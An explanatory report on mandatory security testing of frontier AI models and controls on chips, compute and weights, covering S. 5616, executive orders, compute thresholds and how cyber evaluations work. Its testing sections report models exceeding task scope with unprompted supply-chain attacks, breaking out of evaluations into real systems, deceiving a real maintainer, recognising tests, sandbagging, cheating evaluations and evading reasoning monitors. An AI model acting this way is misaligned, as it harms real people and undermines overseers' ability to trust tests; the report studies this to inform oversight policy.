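# Compulsory security testing of frontier AI models and controls on the means of building them

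## What is proposed, and the terms needed to follow it

Compulsory security testing and controls on inputs are two policies for governing the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Compulsory testing would require a company to test, before releasing such a system, whether the system could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, and whether its protections against that use work. Controls on inputs would restrict who can obtain the chips, computing power, finished models and know-how needed to build such systems. Most of the leading developers are American, and American companies design most of the chips they use, so much of the debate concerns United States law.

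Testing works on developers that a government can already reach. A company with offices, customers and lawyers will probably run a test if the law requires it. The same law is hard to enforce against a group that builds its own system in another country, or against someone who quietly rents enough computers to build one domestically. These are cases of *unsupervised development*, which means building an advanced AI system where no public authority or legally appointed body can see, test or stop the work. Controls on inputs are meant to limit it indirectly, by keeping the ingredients away from people whom no one is watching. The two policies depend on each other, because strict domestic testing is much less useful if a rival can buy the same chips and release an equivalent model untested, and even the tightest chip controls don't stop a well-supplied, law-abiding company from releasing a dangerous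 model by mistake.

### From chip to released model

Nearly every rule in the two policies applies to some step in making a *frontier model*, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time.

Building a frontier model starts with specialised chips that perform very large numbers of simple calculations at once. US export rules already list the advanced ones under numbered classifications, which a new law could cite. A developer needs thousands of these chips, connected closely enough to work on one job, and either builds a data center for them or rents time in someone else's. Renting is a form of *remote access*, the use of a chip or a model over a network without taking possession of it. Remote access complicates any rule written for physical goods, because a renter in another country never imports anything. One answer is the *know-your-customer check*, a provider's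 duty to establish who its customer is and what the service is for.

A model begins as an architecture, a fixed plan of calculations, filled with random numbers. To train a language model, software hides the next fragment of a text, has the model predict it, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across an enormous body of text, the training data. The resulting numbers are the *model weights*. Developers then train the model further, which they call fine-tuning, so that it follows instructions but declines some of them. The weights and architecture are stored as files that anyone with suitable hardware can run. A thief who copies those files gets the whole result of the training without paying for it, so legislators treat the protection of weights as a separate issue.

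*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is only a rough measure of capability, but developers can estimate it before training begins, and lawmakers have used it to set *thresholds*, the levels above which a duty applies. Other thresholds are based on tested capability or company size. A *covered model* is one that is subject to the duties in a given law or order.

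American texts repeatedly use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. It appears in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and the Federal Register (2023) published two days later. The order also covered any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At exactly that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, so a month or so is more realistic. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations.

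*Internal use*, a developer's use of a model inside the company, can go on for months before release or without one. A developer can release a model as a service, keeping the weights on its own machines while customers send in questions over the network. It can then watch for abuse and cut customers off. Or it can release an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and which no one can recall afterwards. Publishing the weights weakens *safeguards* (the training, filters, monitoring and access rules meant to prevent harmful use) because anyone who holds the weights can remove the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. Customers of a service can still copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights through *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers.

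### Testing, reporting and asking permission

A *security test* checks whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it, for example through a cyberattack or a weapon, and whether the model's safeguards hold. Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get the model to do what it should not. A law can attach quite different duties to such a test, and people arguing about "mandatory testing" often confuse them.

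A duty to test requires the developer to run the tests. On its own, it does not require the developer to disclose the results, and the developer may release the model whatever the results are.

A duty to report requires a developer to give the government information. Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to impose such a duty, under which companies would hand over the results of red-team tests that followed guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Until NIST had written that guidance, companies had to report only the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. Companies that had run no such tests had nothing to report. Nothing in the reporting clause delayed a model's release, however alarming the results were.

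Under a duty to obtain permission, the developer must wait until an authority agrees. The established example is *export control*, which requires government permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. American law also counts the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a *deemed export*, so an engineer who shows certain designs to a foreign colleague in California may need a licence. The Commerce Department can also send a company an *is-informed letter*, which notifies it that a named transaction now needs a licence. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that a short-lived regulation of January 2025 extended export controls to model weights for the first time, again with training compute as the threshold.

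*Pre-deployment review* is an examination of a model by a government or an appointed body before its release. It is a form of permission if the developer must wait for the outcome before releasing the model, and a form of reporting otherwise.

### A bill that joined the two policies

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, or S. 5616, combined both policies. Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced it on 19 December 2024 with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. They had drafted it from a framework that, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, was to cover the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models. The bill covers the same three areas.

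| Step | Who would have had a duty | What the bill would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of advanced chips | Sellers | Know-your-customer checks on foreign buyers, and reports on carrying them out |
| Large data centers (10²⁰ operations a second) | Owners | A report of the site's location and owner |
| Rented computing power | Cloud providers | The same checks on foreign customers as for chip sellers |
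| Training | Model developers | Red-teaming standards, cybersecurity standards to protect the weights, and reports on both |
| Release | Anyone seeking to deploy a covered model | A government-designed evaluation, written notice and the results |

A covered model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, accessible to users in the United States, and either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear matters or hacking. Under the bill, a company that trained such a model from scratch or fine-tuned one counted as a developer.

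An Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have run the system. Its head, a new under secretary, would have needed Senate confirmation and a background in national security. Eight agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, would each have had to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office would have designed the evaluation and the developer would have run it, which is why *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, calls it a "take-home test". The test would have had to measure a model against a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without access to any covered model. A model that only helped a determined person do what they could have done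 anyway would not have counted as adding risk. The office could not have required tests for any other danger, such as a model evading human control, which Order 14110 had included in its definition of the models it covered.

After receiving the notice and results, the under secretary could open a review and had 90 days to finish it. If the review found that the developer had not done enough to address one of the listed risks, the under secretary could prohibit deployment by notifying the developer within five days of the review's end. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model carried up to ten years in prison, and failing to comply with any part of the act carried a fine of up to $1 million a day.

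The sponsors compared this to the work of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, and promised "a presumption of approval". The bill does not contain that phrase, but it has a similar effect because it forbids deployment only of a model that the under secretary has already prohibited, and it sets no waiting period. A developer that had tested its model could apparently have released it the morning after submitting the results, before the review took place. The Secretary had power to set timelines by regulation, which might have closed this gap. Without such a regulation, developers had to test and report, but the veto could come after release, when it would be close to useless for an open-weight model.

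The bill's controls on inputs were milder still. Chip sellers and cloud providers would have collected a foreign customer's name, internet address, place of use and ultimate owner, and flagged customers who looked like a security risk. The bill did not cap sales or add a licence requirement. It defined a "United States person" to include any company organised under American law and anyone physically in the country, so a foreign firm's American subsidiary would not have been checked. The release duties did not cover internal use, because the bill defined "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody.

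The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee two weeks before the 118th Congress ended, and it did not become law. *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), its entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, marks it as defunct.

### How the question arose, lapsed and came back

The idea of licensing AI developers reached Congress in May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he favored creating an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Neither proposal became law. The White House instead obtained voluntary safety commitments in July 2023 from a group of leading companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and Biden's October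 order codified them, according to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023).

The order based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, which presidents have routinely used to direct American companies for national security purposes. Donald Trump, for example, used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to control exports of medical goods, according to Roll Call. Companies had to disclose their training plans, their test results, who held their models' weights and how those weights were protected. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking.

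The government used these powers, at least at first. According to a January 2024 White House fact sheet, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, Commerce compelled developers of the most powerful systems to report vital information, "especially AI safety test results". In September 2024 the department's export-control bureau proposed making the reports quarterly, each covering plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

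Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 Biden-era actions and gives no reason specific to AI, though CIO Dive reports that the administration considered the requirement to submit safety test results too burdensome and bad for innovation. The revocation also removed the basis for the proposed quarterly reports.

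The administration's position shifted in 2026 after the debut of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is strong at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to CIO Dive, the model's arrival forced the White House to consider a new role for government in evaluating such risks. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the order Trump signed on 2 June set up voluntary government access to covered models for up to 30 days and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. By November, members of the House had introduced a bill to make such reviews compulsory (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

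## What a security test of a model can show

A law that requires a security test rests on the assumption that the test will show whether a model is dangerous. How well it can do this depends on what the testers measure. The term "security test" covers tests of at least four things: the model's abilities, the strength of its safeguards, its behavior when nobody has asked it to do harm, and how well the company protects the model's weights from theft. A good result on one reveals little about the others.

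### Four kinds of test

A *capability test* measures what a model can do without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Testers disable the filters and give the model tasks that a criminal or a hostile state might want done. A success shows that the model has the ability, at least under the conditions of the test. It doesn't show that a customer could use the ability, since the public version runs with its filters on, or that an attacker could do the same to a real company with people watching its network.

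In a *safeguard test*, testers leave a model's protections on and try to get round them. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, search for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways round a model's safety rules. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the British technology department (DSIT), the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. They still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested. Such results measure how much effort it takes to break a safeguard, but they can't establish that nobody will break it. The effort can also fall suddenly, as when AISI introduced an automated technique in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

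A *test of unprompted behaviour* gives the model a legitimate task and an opportunity to do something it should not. OpenAI built such tests with Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and published the results in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). They counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to the task. The rate for OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% after the company trained it against such behaviour. These tests can show that a model misbehaves in situations resembling the test, but not how often it would misbehave elsewhere. OpenAI also warned that the figures may be inaccurate because models are getting better at recognising when someone is evaluating them.

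An *inspection of weight security* examines how well a company protects its model's weights. Inspectors would check who can reach the files, whether they are encrypted, and whether anyone would notice a large transfer out of the company's systems. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists checkpoint encryption among the protections OpenAI introduced for its GPT-6 Astra model (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights). An inspector can confirm that such a control exists and hire people to try to defeat it. The inspection can't rule out a bribed employee or an undiscovered flaw, and it goes out of date when the company changes its systems. It also doesn't test the model's behaviour, so a company with secure weights could still be selling access to a dangerous model.

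### One evaluation from start to finish

The clearest example of the whole process is a capability test AISI ran in April 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose debut changed the White House's position.

AISI receives models through voluntary agreements with the major developers, so it needs a company's consent before it can start work. As a trusted partner, it can also switch off a developer's cyber filters, and it has commonly done so in cyber tests to see the most a model can do.

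AISI first tested models with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a *cyber range*, a simulated network for practice attacks, called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to the takeover of a whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

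The model made ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). AISI recorded how many steps the model completed in each attempt and whether it reached the end. Mythos Preview reached the end in 3 of the 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps is useful because it shows progress before the first full success, whereas a pass-or-fail score would have put Opus 4.6 level with models that completed very few steps.

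In the final step, the report, the testers have to explain what the score means. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once it had access to the network. AISI did not claim more because the range lacked active defenders, had few defensive tools and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI did not count this as evidence that the model is weak in industrial settings, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computing parts of the range.

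About a month after these results, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In the meantime, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved The Last Ones in 2 of 10, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported. Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, 3 solves in 10 is compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from about 26% to 88%, so the apparent doubling from 3 to 6 could be luck. This uncertainty doesn't affect the finding that these models can complete the attack.

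Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The simulated company has stronger defences, and the designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, announced that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished; an unrelated fault cut short one other run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, less than half the time and cost of GPT-6 Astra's median run.

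Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports several caveats: the models' safeguards were off, the network had automated protection but no security team responding to alerts, and AISI had disabled one set of Windows protections because they ran badly in the simulation. A set-up error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Its deputy chief technology officer still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

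Separate results from a private tester support part of that caution. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 59% on a set of long attack scenarios, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score on evading detection was essentially unchanged at 52%. A test on a simulated network that no one is monitoring rewards the skills that improved but hardly measures evasion.

### What GPT-6 Astra did without being asked

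Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI also tested whether the model, while working on a security task in a simulation, would attack software outside the limits of its assignment without being prompted to. AISI looked in particular for supply-chain attacks, which reach victims by corrupting software that they trust and install. The model's cyber filters were off during the test.

GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported on 29 September. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which neither older model did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best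 judgement. It sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

A capability test could not have produced this finding. GPT-6 Astra is better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could still have stayed within its limits. AISI said the main weakness of its results was that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation. AISI concluded only that the model might attempt the same thing outside one. The 29.2% is the rate for one designed situation with the filters off, not the chance that a customer's copy will attack someone.

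### What CAISI has published

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. Several of its 2026 assessments cover Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without any company's cooperation.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models overall, though it was the most capable Chinese model the center had assessed, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance so that it could not pick them afterwards to suit a conclusion. DeepSeek's own technical report had shown a model competitive with the American frontier, but CAISI found weaker performance on tests missing from that report, including a private software-engineering benchmark and a set of hacking challenges. This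 gap could arise without DeepSeek falsifying anything, because a developer that chooses its own benchmarks can report only the flattering ones. A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could likewise choose benchmarks on which the model scores poorly.

A later assessment found GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. CAISI and AISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability. AISI compared open and closed models and estimated that open models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Testing today's closed models therefore gives some warning of what people will later be able to download without filters. The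 NCSC expects open models with cyber ability comparable to Astra's during 2027.

CAISI has also tested the security of products. In 2025 it examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two previously unknown flaws. Its staff first thought the flaws useless to an attacker, and the product would have passed if they had stopped there. After more work, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

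### Why passing proves less than failing

A test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but it can't prove that a model is unable to, because a capable model may fail every attempt by chance. A model that succeeds one time in five on average will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time (0.8^10). More attempts reduce this error, but they don't correct other kinds of error.

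The testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token cap, and AISI expected it to go further with more tokens. In separate work, AISI showed that raising such caps changes models' measured capability and even how fast the frontier appears to move. Human steering or better *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model tools and memory, could also improve results. AISI said that the models that solved the Zero Energy range every time were probably more capable than it had shown. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has run an exercise to evaluate ten methods of detecting it.

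Models may recognise that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI placed an AI agent inside a sealed test environment, with countermeasures meant to hide where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that can do this could in principle behave well only during tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the model, has a section on models reasoning about how they will be graded. Six days after publication OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is one way to detect whether it is changing its behaviour for a test, but OpenAI found that Astra could evade such monitoring when testers instructed it to try.

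The time available also limits what a test can show. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, and GPT-6 Astra's median run on it lasted 42.6 hours. A reviewer who gets a model for up to 30 days, as under the June 2026 executive order, can run a range like that if it already exists but cannot build one for an ability nobody foresaw. If breaking a safeguard now takes hours instead of minutes, as in the jailbreak figures, a newer model that is only slower to break will pass a short session that would have exposed an older one. CAISI made a related argument for public red-teaming competitions, which is that a fixed list of attacks does not reflect how real adversaries keep inventing new attacks and tailoring them to the target.

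Finally, the model can change after the test, especially if its weights are open. In October 2026 AISI examined a safeguard for open-weight protein models, which predict or design biological molecules. The developer removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI found the method effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Passing a test would therefore not show that altered copies of the model are safe.

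Failures can mislead too. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model may get a high score by a route the testers did not intend to measure. Set-up errors, like the one in Zero Energy, can also make a task easier. But a failure leaves much more to examine than a pass does, because other people can go through the record of what the model did and argue about whether it counts.

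OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows one way to act on an unclear result. Under the company's internal rules, a model reaches the "Critical" cyber level if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that the model's preliminary test results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" that level. After further investigation, it concluded that the model met the threshold. OpenAI thus treated being unable to rule out danger as significant in itself. A law that recognized only a pass or a fail would not account for that intermediate result.

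### Test scores and real-world help

Even an accurate score describes only what a model does on a test, while a government mostly cares about what people could do with the model. The two can differ a lot, as measurements in biology show. According to the British release of December 2025, models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they once could not have done.

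*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026, tested that kind of help in a laboratory. The researchers gave 153 novices a series of practical tasks relevant to work with viruses. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence, against about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but no single difference was statistically significant.

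The result is a good reason not to convert exam scores directly into estimates of danger, but it is weaker as reassurance. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and the participants used models from mid-2025. The trial also measured help to novices, so it can't show whether people with training would gain more or less from a model than novices would.

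The same question arises with cyber scores, where the evidence is less controlled. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the argument that people had exaggerated the danger of Mythos. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. That is fair evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but GPT-5.5 had safeguards at launch, so the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show whether its cyber abilities were harmless or the safeguards held them back.

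### When the test itself does damage

In a capability test, testers turn off some of a model's protections and ask it to attack something. Such tests went wrong in several places at once in July 2026, and a law that compels them would have to deal with this hazard.

In the largest case, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke out of it and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cyber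 evaluations, because a mistake had left an outside company's test environment connected to the open internet.

AISI also had an incident, described in its *Incident Report*, during an exercise of 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for 2. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. The agents had not escaped, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools. It had not told them how they could and could not use that access.

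AISI and Anthropic published further findings on the case on 23 October. Anthropic replayed the episode from a particular point in the record, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0–13%, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI edited the model's summary of events to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The rate of attack did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often agreed that the attack would be harmful but went ahead anyway, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. Testers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, but in this case a model behaved worse when it mistook real people for part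 of a test.

More cases have come out since. In one reported by Help Net Security, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files. The prime minister confirmed the break-in in September.

AISI's recommendations to other evaluators mostly concern containment. Testers should have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and should limit what an agent can reach before the run starts. Monitoring should be live and able to block an action. In July, general security monitoring detected the problem only after data had begun to leave, although AISI then stopped the runs within about an hour. Testers should also check that the intended route to a solution works, because the instructions given to some of the July agents made the task look impossible by legitimate means.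 And they should assume that a capable model may try to go beyond what it is allowed to do. AISI had also scanned about 40,000 of its old transcripts for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Containing a model makes a test less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, and it tested GPT-6 Astra's unprompted behaviour on simulated targets, so the model could not touch a live system. But the model may have been able to tell from the simulated targets that it was in a test.

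## Which models are tested, and at what moment

A testing law has to define which models it covers and when their developers must test them. Legislators usually want to cover the "most powerful" models "before deployment", but neither phrase is easy to turn into law. To identify the most powerful models, they have used training compute, company size or the model's performance on a test. Several bills combine two of these.

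### Thresholds by training compute

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a general-purpose model above this threshold may pose "systemic risk" and that its provider must evaluate it. American bills and orders usually set the threshold ten times higher. Executive Order 14110 and S. 5616 both used 10²⁶, as did a 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, also uses it. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) noted that no known model had passed 10²⁶, so the American threshold at first applied only to future models.

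A compute threshold is attractive mainly because a developer can know before training whether it is covered. The FRONTIER Act uses this by treating a company as a "frontier developer" once it has started training a model that meets the threshold.

However, compute is only a rough guide to ability. A company that trains inefficiently can pass 10²⁶ operations, end up with a mediocre model and still have to test it. Missing a capable model that falls below the threshold matters more. A model built for biology can be dangerous at a small fraction of the threshold, which is why Order 14110 set a lower threshold for such models. A model trained by distillation can acquire some of a larger model's abilities with little compute. A training threshold also ignores computation spent when the model is in use, although AISI has shown that models can do more when they are allowed more tokens.

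The wording of a law can close some of these gaps. The FRONTIER Act adds the computation used in later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training in two. But its definition doesn't mention the computation used to train the larger model that a distilled model learned from.

### How a compute threshold ages

Researchers keep finding better training methods and better data, so the same ability takes less computation each year. Suppose training a model to some level of hacking skill takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the requirement falls by a constant factor *r* every year. After *t* years, it takes 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ FLOP.

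| Years from now | Requirement falls 3-fold a year | Requirement falls 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |

At the 3-fold rate, a model with this skill could fall below the EU's threshold after about 2.1 years. At the 6-fold rate, it would take 1.3 years, and after four years the model would need less computation than even the 10²³ threshold that Order 14110 set for biological models.

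The true rate is uncertain. Epoch AI, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold fall could take from less than a year and a half to almost four years. The estimate was based on how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, so the rate for a particular dangerous skill today could be quite different.

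This kind of ageing affects the newest models least, because developers keep using more computation, which keeps frontier models above a fixed threshold. Models that match an earlier frontier with much less computation can fall below it. A fixed threshold therefore works reasonably well if the law is meant to cover the newest and least understood models. If the law is meant to cover models with a particular ability, such as taking over a company network, the threshold will eventually miss some that have it, although defences may have improved by then.

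As chips get cheaper and more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, a fixed threshold can also start to cover models that have become ordinary. The FRONTIER Act addresses only this problem. A Commerce Department official would review the threshold at least every two years, taking account of gains in efficiency, but could only raise it. Under the 2025 bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Biometric Update reports that it would take effect only if Congress approved it. Congress could raise or lower the threshold, but probably not quickly.

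Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, discuss the objection that such thresholds may soon become obsolete. They develop the usual reply, which is that compute should serve only as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and tests of those models should then determine what the developer must do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise argues that high-stakes decisions should not be based directly on compute, because it is an even less direct measure of risk than capability is.

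This is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds cover harmless models, since the worst result is an unnecessary test. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, because nobody looks more closely at a model below the threshold. The EU's law partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it, but the Commission first has to find out about the model.

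### Thresholds by company size

Legislators add a company-size threshold mainly to spare small companies and universities the cost of compliance. California's SB 53 sets two levels of requirements. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, a developer above the compute threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue has to publish a safety framework and a report on each model it releases, while a developer that meets only the compute threshold has to provide a less detailed report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, would have exempted every developer with $50 million or less in revenue.

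A company can easily tell from its accounts whether it meets a revenue threshold, but a laboratory funded by investors can train a very capable model before it sells anything. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a "large" developer as one that both took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, whose safety practices a licensed outside body would assess, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company that had spent $12 billion and earned nothing would fall into neither group.

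Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework from Anthropic that would cover developers of very large models if they either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would not cover a small group that fine-tunes a powerful open-weight model into something more dangerous, because doing so doesn't require that much revenue or spending.

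The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, has a different timing problem. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system if training cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and if a company offering the system to others earned at least $500 million from it the year before. Read literally, this would exclude a new system, however capable, until it had a year of sales.

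The $100 million figure was used before in California's SB 1047, which never became law and covered only models that cost more than that in computing power. An earlier California State Assembly analysis noted that only the legislature could change the definition. A limit in dollars stops covering models with a given ability even sooner than a limit in operations does, because better methods reduce the number of operations that ability requires and cheaper chips also reduce the price of each operation.

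### Thresholds by tested capability

The executive order of June 2026 bases its threshold on what a model can do. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model reaches that level, after consulting other officials. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that developers can ask for that decision while a model is still under development.

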